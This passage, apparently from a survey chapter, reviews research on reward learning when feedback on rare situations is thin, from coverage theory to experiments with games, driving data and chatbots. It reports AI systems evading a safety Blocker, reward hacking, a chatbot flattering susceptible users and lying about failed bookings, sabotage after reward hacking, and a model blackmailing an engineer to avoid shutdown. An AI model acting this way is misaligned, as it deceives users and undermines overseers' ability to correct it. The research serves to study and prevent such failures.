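Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated such an effect for a chatbot answering 58 trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief. The original model chose the user's wrong answer over the correct one 3.1% of the time. Optimising the model for the scores of an automated judge that favoured agreement with the user raised this error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then tried to correct the judge with true labels for individual answers. When they drew 256 answers from the original model, the error rate stayed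 above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct. When they drew the answers from a distribution that favours answers an optimised model might give, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every answer took more than 14,000 draws from the original model and about 450 from the alternative. In this test each label corrected only one answer, so the judge could not generalise.

The same researchers also trained a model to write clinical notes. Their automated judge rewarded notes that documented vital signs, whether or not the doctor and patient had mentioned them. At first, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After the researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the original model, training raised that share to 19.8%. It fell to 1.0% when they instead used eight notes from the alternative distribution. A stronger language model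 supplied the labels in place of physicians, but the norm against inventing medical findings is real.

Optimisation can't make emergencies, at one step in 10,000, more common in the same way. Suppose the best and worst conduct in an ordinary step differ by one point, and blocking an emergency team costs c points. If a robot behaves perfectly except that it blocks every team, its regret is about

$$\frac{0.0001\,c}{0.9999 + 0.0001\,c}$$

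If c is 1, the regret is 0.0001, which hardly matters. For the regret to reach 0.1, blocking a team must be about 1,100 times as bad as the worst ordinary step. Proposition 3.3 doesn't apply here, because the robot spends nearly all its time in ordinary corridors that the data covers well.

Penalizing a breach that heavily also makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. The range of R grows to about 1,100 points, while the average reward per step still differs by only about one point between the best and worst policies. The permitted average error therefore falls from seven millionths of the range to about six billionths.

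### Coverage conditions

The ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) measures how far training has moved a policy beyond its data, if the comparisons come from the starting model. For the harmful reply above, the ratio is about 6,900. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest such ratio, C, to compare two ways of training. *Offline* methods such as DPO learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. *Online* RLHF also fits its reward model to fixed comparisons, but it then uses that model to score new responses that the policy generates during training.

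The paper proves that offline methods need *global* coverage, which means C is finite for every possible policy. The data source must therefore have some chance of producing every possible response. Under global coverage, a policy falls short of the best one by at most order C√ε, where ε is now the average squared error of the reward on the data.

DPO can go badly wrong when the data leave out some possible responses, even if its errors on the data are small. Suppose there are three possible responses and the starting model produces only two of them. If DPO's implied scores for those two are each 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, both of their probabilities fall by about 9.5%. Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which never appears in the data. The penalty for moving away from the starting model should prevent this, but DPO applies it only to responses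 in the data.

Online RLHF penalizes the policy for diverging from the starting model, and it measures that divergence on the responses the policy produces. If all learned scores lie between −R′ and R′ and the penalty has weight β, the divergence stays below 2R′/β, so the data needs to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee under this weaker, *local* condition. The guarantee may still be poor, because with scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the policy can make a single response up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the starting model does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially as the policy moves away from its data.

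Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy improves helps with thin data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that each large enough batch produces a better policy, whose responses make the next batch more informative. A learner with a fixed dataset can need a hundred times as many comparisons to reduce its error tenfold, while one that keeps sampling from its current policy needs only a fixed number of additional comparisons for the same reduction.

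But this improves coverage of responses, not prompts. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse, the policy generates the responses, while the prompts always come from the same distribution. Prompts about emergencies therefore stay as rare in each new batch as in the first, even as the policy improves.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts only partly substitutes for collecting more prompts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed data with several scored responses per prompt in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, part of their error bound shrinks only as the number of different prompts grows. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the data has enough prompts, the bound for learning from score differences depends on the total number of responses instead.

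Guarantees also weaken when the prompts in use differ from those in training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends its guarantee to a new distribution of prompts only if the training prompts cover that distribution well. If the hospital moves its robot to a department where emergencies take up one step in 100, emergencies become 100 times as common as in the training data. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) proposes training a second policy to generate informative prompts, so that the prompts change along with the responses.

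### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the reward model's largest mistakes matters as well as their frequency. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

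If the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and gaining no true value. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. A policy can raise its average learned reward by at least one point by shifting 0.1% of its probability to outcomes with errors above 1,000. Its divergence from the starting model is then only about 0.013. With errors above a million, the policy needs to shift only 0.0001% of its probability for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. With an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 1 in both cases, so a penalty on divergence would still work.

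The failures in this example stay rare after training. A chatbot could behave like its starting model in 999 replies out of 1,000 and get most of its learned reward from the remaining one. The penalty is averaged over all replies, so this change would barely increase it.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. For example, the scores of 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If the highest-scoring input they found were used 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and it measured rewards rather than errors.

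Besides light tails, the theorem that guarantees a good outcome requires the error to be independent of the true value, which the researchers think is false in practice. Thin data is one reason to agree, since a reward model is likely to make larger errors about kinds of conduct that people seldom judged.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can remove information about how high the stakes are. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its rewards were capped. If the hospital robot's scores could not go below −1, blocking an emergency team might score no worse than blocking a doorway.

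### From worst cases to trained networks

The theorems describe the worst reward model consistent with the data, which may not be the one that training produces. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. A network that has learned to score bomb-making instructions low in a dozen languages may well also score them low when they are full of cat emojis. The theorems show that low average error can't guarantee low regret, but only experiments can establish how often real training fails.

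If the reward depends on a limited number of features that many situations share, the data needs to vary along those features but need not contain every situation. Kim and colleagues define coverage this way and note that it can be far better than the probability ratios suggest. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the best one is missing from the data. DPO can still learn to favour the missing response because the responses share features, but without shared features it can favour a bad response by mistake.

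Shared features help most with norms that resemble common ones and least with exceptions that override the common norms, such as the emergency team's priority, which depends on a feature present only in emergencies.

### Pessimism and its cost

A standard remedy for thin data is *pessimism*, which means choosing actions by a cautious estimate of their value instead of the best guess. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as subtracting a penalty proportional to the uncertainty about each state–action pair. Suppose a familiar route has an estimated score of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.03, and an unfamiliar route has an estimated score of 3.0 with a standard error of 2.4. A robot that goes by the best guess picks the unfamiliar route. If the penalty is two standard errors, the scores become about 1.9 and −1.8, and the robot takes the familiar route.

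Pessimism needs some adjustment for RLHF because comparisons determine only differences between scores. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) considers every reward function that is statistically consistent with the answers and selects the policy whose lowest score across them is highest. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the data then no longer has to cover every policy. A pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data covers well, since it does not favor a policy for a high score that rests on a few lucky labels. However, the approach is hard to apply at scale. Song and colleagues note that one method with explicit pessimism requires too much computation for large language models.

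The main drawback of pessimism is that it also rejects good actions that the data covers poorly. Rashidinejad and Tian developed a pessimistic method that finds the best policy in their example with an overrated poor option, but falls more than 0.2 short of it in their example with an underrated good option. They therefore added a procedure that largely ignores labels on rarely compared pairs and keeps the starting model's preferences for those pairs. This works well only if those preferences are already good in rare cases, which may be true of a language model but would not be true of a robot trained from scratch.

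Pessimism also works better for situations that an agent can avoid. The robot can avoid an unfamiliar shortcut, but not an emergency that begins around it. Once it is in the team's way, the data may cover every available action poorly, including backing out by the shortest route. If the penalties for these actions are similar, they cancel out, and the ranking depends on the same unreliable estimates as before. If they differ, the robot will favour whatever it has done most often, such as continuing with its delivery.

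## Experiments with simulated agents and driving data

An agent can behave badly in a rare state even after it has learned how to behave there. Once it learns to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting experience of it, and further training on other experience can erase what it learned. Two early experiments with simple games show how this happens and how much human labour it takes to prevent the accidents.

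### Agents that forget disasters

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent whose neural network estimates the total future reward of each available action. In their game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left or right at each turn. Higher positions earn more reward, but a player who goes too far right falls off and the game ends. A good policy need only go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it switched to moving right everywhere and began to fall again.

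A DQN trains on samples of its own past experience. As the agent improves, falls make up a shrinking share of these samples, even if the researchers keep every experience. Each update for the middle of the hill also shifts the network's estimates near the edge, and eventually the data contains too few falls to correct them. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty affects the network only while the samples include falls.

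Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts how likely the agent is to meet disaster within a few steps. Half of its training examples come from a store of dangerous states and half from a store of safe ones, however rare dangerous states become in play. The agent loses λF points at each step, where F is the predicted probability of disaster and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 games. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, the agents scored more points. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before.

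The researchers also showed an ordinary DQN its disasters more often, but this did not help. Better coverage of the disasters was therefore not enough, and the agent seems to have needed a warning several steps ahead.

The penalty reduces reward only slightly if a good policy seldom comes near danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and ε at one in 10,000, the loss is at most 0.004. But the method suits dangers that an agent can stay away from. An emergency can begin around the hospital robot, which would then receive some penalty even while backing out correctly.

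### A person who blocks every disaster

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn without causing a single disaster. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a disastrous action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

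The researchers chose disasters that a person could avert at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. When the human and then the Blocker supervised them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

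A comparison agent in Pong received the penalties, but after the initial human phase nothing blocked its actions. The penalty was larger than anything it could gain in a game, yet it never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained agent attempted the disaster:

| | Network still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses actions at random according to their probabilities | 0.012 per game | 0.003 per game |
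| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 per game | 0 |

Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a disastrous action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting such actions only when it stopped learning, which suggests that forgetting caused the attempts.

In Road Runner, the agent found a way around the Blocker. If the character dies at the right moment, the player repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there to be killed. This position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The position was rare only in the training data, since the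 agent went there constantly once it had learned that this raised its score. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20, so some of the failure came from wrong labels rather than missing ones.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out the human labour needed:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

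t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of disasters needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations per disaster. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four hours. But ρ rises as the agent improves. The table applies the formula to the researchers' example of an agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone and, with the same t and N, to the hospital robot.

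| Case | Observations per disaster | Watching time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 166 | 4 hours |
| Pong, experienced agent | 100,000 | 110 days |
| Robot that blocks the team in half of emergencies | 20,000 | 22 days |
| Robot that blocks the team in 1% of emergencies | 1,000,000 | 3 years |

An emergency team is also harder to recognise than the bottom of a screen, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

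Human intervention is now an established way to train physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction. It proposes a second agent to do most of this, with a human as backup.

### ReQueST: asking about imagined behaviour

Saunders and colleagues suggested reducing the labour by seeking out disasters, which lowers ρ. ReQueST, the algorithm that Reddy and colleagues motivated with the trolley problem, does this in imagination. It works as follows:

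1. An agent explores the environment, and a network learns from the recordings how the environment behaves. This *environment model* can generate new trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and estimate how likely each one is.
2. The algorithm generates one trajectory for each of four purposes.
3. A person labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several reward models train on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
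5. An agent uses the environment model and the average of the reward models to plan its actions.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the environment model and J is one of four measures:

- *Uncertainty*, or how much the reward models disagree. A label here is likely to change their predictions.
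- *Predicted reward*. If a high-scoring trajectory is actually bad, the person can correct the error before an agent exploits it.
- *Predicted harm*, the negative of predicted reward. This adds unsafe behaviour that a competent agent would seldom show.
- *Novelty*, or distance from everything the person has already labelled.

The weight λ controls realism. If it is zero, the search may produce scenes that make no sense to the person or never occur in practice. If it is very large, the search stays close to familiar behaviour and finds few scenes worth asking about.

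Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner farthest from the trap, so it almost never reached it. In the test, the agent started in the corner near the trap and had to get around it to the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two baselines used only queries about places that an agent visited in training. They did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

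These results come from a deliberately favourable test. A program that knew the true rewards answered the queries in place of a person. The researchers wrote the environment model by hand and set λ to zero, so each query could jump from the starting point to any place on the map. They call this a sanity check in which unrealistic queries should win. A simpler method that picked places on the map at random also learned about the trap, though more slowly, so much of the advantage came from being able to ask about places the agent had not visited. The trap was also out of distribution for the baselines, and the result doesn't show how they would have done with a few examples of it.

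A harder test used a car-racing game with image inputs and a learned environment model. The agent did best when every query had to be possible according to that model. Removing the predicted-harm queries hurt performance most, because without them the car seldom left the road and the reward model was trained on few examples of it doing so.

When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. With a fixed number of labels, labeling more unusual situations means labeling fewer ordinary ones, so the method helps only if the unusual situations occur in use or matter a great deal.

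### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. An agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, in a three-dimensional arena. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. In another, the agent had to avoid two red blocks, because the distance between them indicated its reward and pushing them would corrupt that feedback.

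Twenty contractors first explored the arenas for eight hours each, trying to see as much as possible without doing anything unsafe. These 160 person-hours produced about 10 million frames for the environment model. One contractor then watched short clips generated by that model and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. Labelling the first 500 clips, which showed random behaviour, took eight hours. Labelling another 200, which showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low, took two hours.

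In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors' mistakes during exploration caused all of ReQueST's falls. The trained ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. In the version with blocks, the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level. It then hardly did the task. Only the ReQueST agents could do it.

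Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and repeated the process, including the human feedback. The agents were about as safe as before. They could still learn to avoid falling because contractors marked a clip down as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, whether or not it fell. The environment model must therefore show either the danger or its approach, and people must recognise it. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a very small difference in behaviour separates safety from disaster.

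This requirement is a serious problem for states that are rare in the world. If contractors recorded 10 million frames in hospital corridors and emergencies took up one frame in 10,000, the recordings would contain about 1,000 frames of emergencies, or 17 seconds at the frame rate in this experiment. An environment model would probably draw the emergency team badly or not at all, and a contractor can't judge how a robot treats people who are missing from the clip.

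Even examples of the agent eating apples were scarce. In a variant closer to the original method, contractors marked only the moments when the agent ate an apple or came near danger. About 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agents barely managed to eat one. Curves worked better because they rewarded approaching an apple, which happened far more often. To use the curves well, the researchers also adjusted the training batches so that 40% of the examples showed the agent near an apple and 30% near danger.

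Rahtz and colleagues also found it hard to tell in advance whether a reward model was good enough. Its error on held-out feedback predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the clips didn't match the situations the agent later met. They chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which wouldn't be possible where a failure could hurt someone.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

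Developers often know roughly what they want and can write a reward that is correct in most situations. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human comparisons only to correct such a reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction g to the hand-written reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

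where s′ is the state that follows action a. At first g is zero. An agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as an older system or an imitation of human practice. The correction then trains on the answers, and the cycle repeats.

A comparison doesn't show which part of the reward was wrong, so the method makes two assumptions about where the error is. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps g close to zero for both behaviours. If it ranks the pair wrongly, training tends to lower the worse behaviour's score and leave the better one's unchanged, because the researchers reason that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by scoring something too highly. Both assumptions lose influence over time so the data can override them.

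In one test, an agent controlled a group of self-driving cars, and the written reward was the average speed of traffic. The agent learned to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. In other tests, agents kept pandemic lockdowns strict when few people were infected, saved money on insulin in ways that harmed the patient, or stood at a sprinkler that made unwatered tomatoes look watered. After two rounds of corrections, the method outperformed all the alternatives in three of these environments and matched the best one in the traffic test. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

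Its advantage comes largely from the choice of pairs. By the earlier formula 2q(1−q), at most half of the pairs from a single policy set a breach against compliance. If the two behaviours come from policies that break the norm with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the fraction is

$$q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1)$$

If the trained agent always blocks the ramp and the reference policy never does, every pair compares blocking the ramp with not blocking it. A competing method also corrected the written reward, but it chose the pairs for which its predictions were most uncertain. It did worse even with many comparisons, so choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was a poor way to find what was wrong with the reward.

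The method is well suited to states that are rare in the data but not in the agent's own behavior. Human drivers seldom block an on-ramp deliberately, but the agent did so as soon as this raised its reward, and the behavior appeared in the next round of comparisons. An agent that obstructs emergency teams, however, will still meet one only once in 10,000 steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories, up to 5,760 steps long in the insulin test, and a trajectory of that length would include an emergency about 44% of the time, but a single preference judgment would have to cover both the emergency and thousands of ordinary steps. The experiments also used simulated judges that chose according to the true reward. In the insulin test, performance eventually got worse when an agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than usual, so the repair had not removed every error.

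### Rare situations on real roads

A company with enough recordings can search them for rare states instead of inventing them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, built this way. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, showing situations that together account for less than 0.03% of driving. Examples include a cyclist losing control, furniture or animals on the road, and a worker directing traffic around a building site. Some segments test the same kind of norm as the hospital robot's, such as the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle.

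The search first used automatic rules to find particular events, based on labels that Waymo's software had attached to the recordings, and a language model to find unusual objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, this left 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%. The rules could easily have missed situations that Waymo's software failed to recognise, so the dataset may lack some of the strangest events.

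Waymo's raters first found the earliest moment at which the problem was visible. Software proposed up to 64 paths the car might take over the next five seconds, then narrowed them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The raters picked three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when several faults occurred together. With this procedure, the options nearly always differ and at least one is acceptable, which is not guaranteed in ordinary comparisons.

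A new model earns points by predicting a path close to one that the raters scored. For cars travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Within the tolerance, the model gets the raters' score s. Outside it, the score falls to

$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where d is the larger of the two errors, measured in units of its tolerance. A path 20% beyond the tolerance of a 10-point path therefore gets about 6.3. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and can't go below 4.

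The best model that Xu and colleagues describe, Poutine, averaged 7.986, and five others averaged between 7.54 and 7.78. All six averages are above 6, which raters treated as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. But a model could average 8 by scoring 8 in every segment, or by scoring 10 in two-thirds of the segments and 4, the lowest possible score, in the rest. A harmless detour and a collision can both score 4, so the scores don't always show how severe a failure was.

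In one controlled comparison, data about rare situations helped only a little. Training a model on the dataset raised its score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it views from several cameras added 0.08, and letting it sample several answers added 0.09. Among the published models, the choice of reward also seemed to matter. Poutine trained on the raters' scores, while a similar model that trained to match the path the car actually took scored lower, at 7.556. The two models also differed in data and design, so it is uncertain whether the reward explains the gap.

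Every test segment is rare, and Xu and colleagues report no scores from ordinary driving, so the dataset can't show whether models do worse in rare situations than in common ones. The models also predict paths from fixed recordings, so their predictions don't affect what happens next. To show that the segments were unusual, the researchers had a language model rate each scene's rarity, but its instructions also included complexity and risk, so the ratings don't separate rare situations from high-stakes ones.

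### Agents that break a norm they meet all the time

If violations came only from a shortage of examples, agents should learn a norm that applies constantly and that everyone around them enforces. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing an agent as a newcomer in a simulated community, a small grid world with five to nine other characters. The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm, such as leaving by a particular door, alternating between moving and waiting, or queuing in a zigzag. All 50 norms are arbitrary, so the models are unlikely to know them already.

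An agent can always break the norm, but it then loses points and carries a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then carries out new errands using its final answer. The researchers arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm always fails.

| Agent | Finished the errands without a violation | Errand goals reached |
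|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |

Each test had two goals, so Claude Opus 5 left at most about 9% of the tests unfinished. It therefore finished its errands but broke the norm in at least 36% of the tests. Human participants managed 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it overstates typical human performance.

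The models used little of the ample evidence they had. Their beliefs about the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though they kept breaking it and seeing the crosses. They learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations and almost nothing from watching others comply. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other characters move that close 173 times without punishment, but changed its mind only after receiving a cross itself.

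Training helped only modestly. Li and colleagues taught a small language model to choose permitted actions and to judge other characters' actions, then tested it on new norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. They also trained DQNs from scratch for a million steps on each norm. The best DQN finished without a violation 12.7% of the time, but it mostly failed to learn the errands, reaching only 16% of its goals. One DQN learned the errands perfectly when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, so the penalized DQN's failure resembles the stalling merchant's more than a disregard for the norm.

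*NormGym* shows that frequent examples and penalties aren't always enough to prevent norm violations. But it doesn't test preference data, and its norms are much harder to guess than a rule about emergency teams. The model that was told the norm succeeded 90.7% of the time, which suggests that developers could prevent many of these failures by stating the norm, if they know what it is.

Rare norms would also be harder to pick up because of how these models learn. In a hospital with one emergency per 10,000 steps, a 200-step introduction has a 2% chance of including one. A robot that learned mainly from its own violations would have to get in the way of a real emergency team before it learned to keep clear.

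## Experiments with language models trained on feedback

A language model may encode a norm that its preference data leaves out, but that doesn't guarantee that its outputs will follow the norm. Several experiments since 2024 have tested whether the good conduct that models learn in ordinary conversations extends to situations where the feedback was missing or wrong.

### Users who reward bad advice

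Some chatbot companies want to train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by language models, which rated its replies. KTO, a training method that uses single replies labelled good or bad instead of pairs, then made the liked replies more likely.

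In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as violence, theft or drugs. Most users gave sensible ratings. The rest had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when cues other than gullibility distinguished these users.

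The training data included susceptible users, who were 200 times as common as the hospital robot's emergencies, but their feedback rewarded the wrong conduct. The experiment therefore shows the effect of bad feedback in a rare state, not of absent feedback. Despite good feedback in 98% of conversations, the chatbot still behaved badly in the other 2%, because it could learn to behave differently with susceptible users. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

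Williams and colleagues then mixed in the safety datasets HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The quality of the safety data may partly explain this. KTO needs labels for single replies, so the researchers labeled each preferred reply as good and each rejected one as bad. But Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF are harmful, so this labeling trains the model to imitate harmful replies that were merely preferred to worse ones.

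Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before training. Adding the safety data improved scores on these tests but did not remove the harm from the therapy conversations.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not always. In a booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had worked. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

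These results come from simulated users, and nobody knows how many real users would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its replies.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct with tools

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example of missing feedback. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious people. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks,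 where the model acts through tools.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and telling the model during the programming tasks that cheating was acceptable there. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to the other misbehaviour. Only the second remedy improves the coverage of the feedback, so thin coverage was one cause among others.

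A similar problem had appeared in Anthropic's commercial models in 2025, when its researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. They also considered whether the safety training had rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spilled over from training on other skills. Against both explanations, they report that models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. However, their test runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is stronger evidence against the first explanation than the second.

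Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety data gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test that gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude.

In one experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to training tasks that had mostly contained a harmful request and little else. They left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were useless for the tasks, and a human user was always present, but the model improved somewhat faster on the agent dilemmas than it did when trained on the plain chats alone.

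Other researchers have put the same harmful request to a model with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 sets of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. A safety reminder in the instructions usually helped:

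| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusal in chat, neutral instructions | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

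Larger commercial models had the same weakness. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for interactions in which a model refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which it refused in words (79%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the difference between models again came from how often they used tools. With neutral instructions, 76% to 89% of interactions with at least one tool call included a forbidden one, depending on the model.

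Neither comparison varied the training data, so neither establishes what caused the gap in behaviour. Two other experiments did vary the training data. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), four already safety-trained models scored poorly on 144 simulated agent tasks. Safety training on agent tasks greatly improved their scores, and 84% of the improvement survived later training for helpfulness. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, was sometimes enough. It reduced harmful tool use by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, which still used tools for nearly all harmless requests. The same training did not work cleanly on every model.

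### Training on reasons and principles

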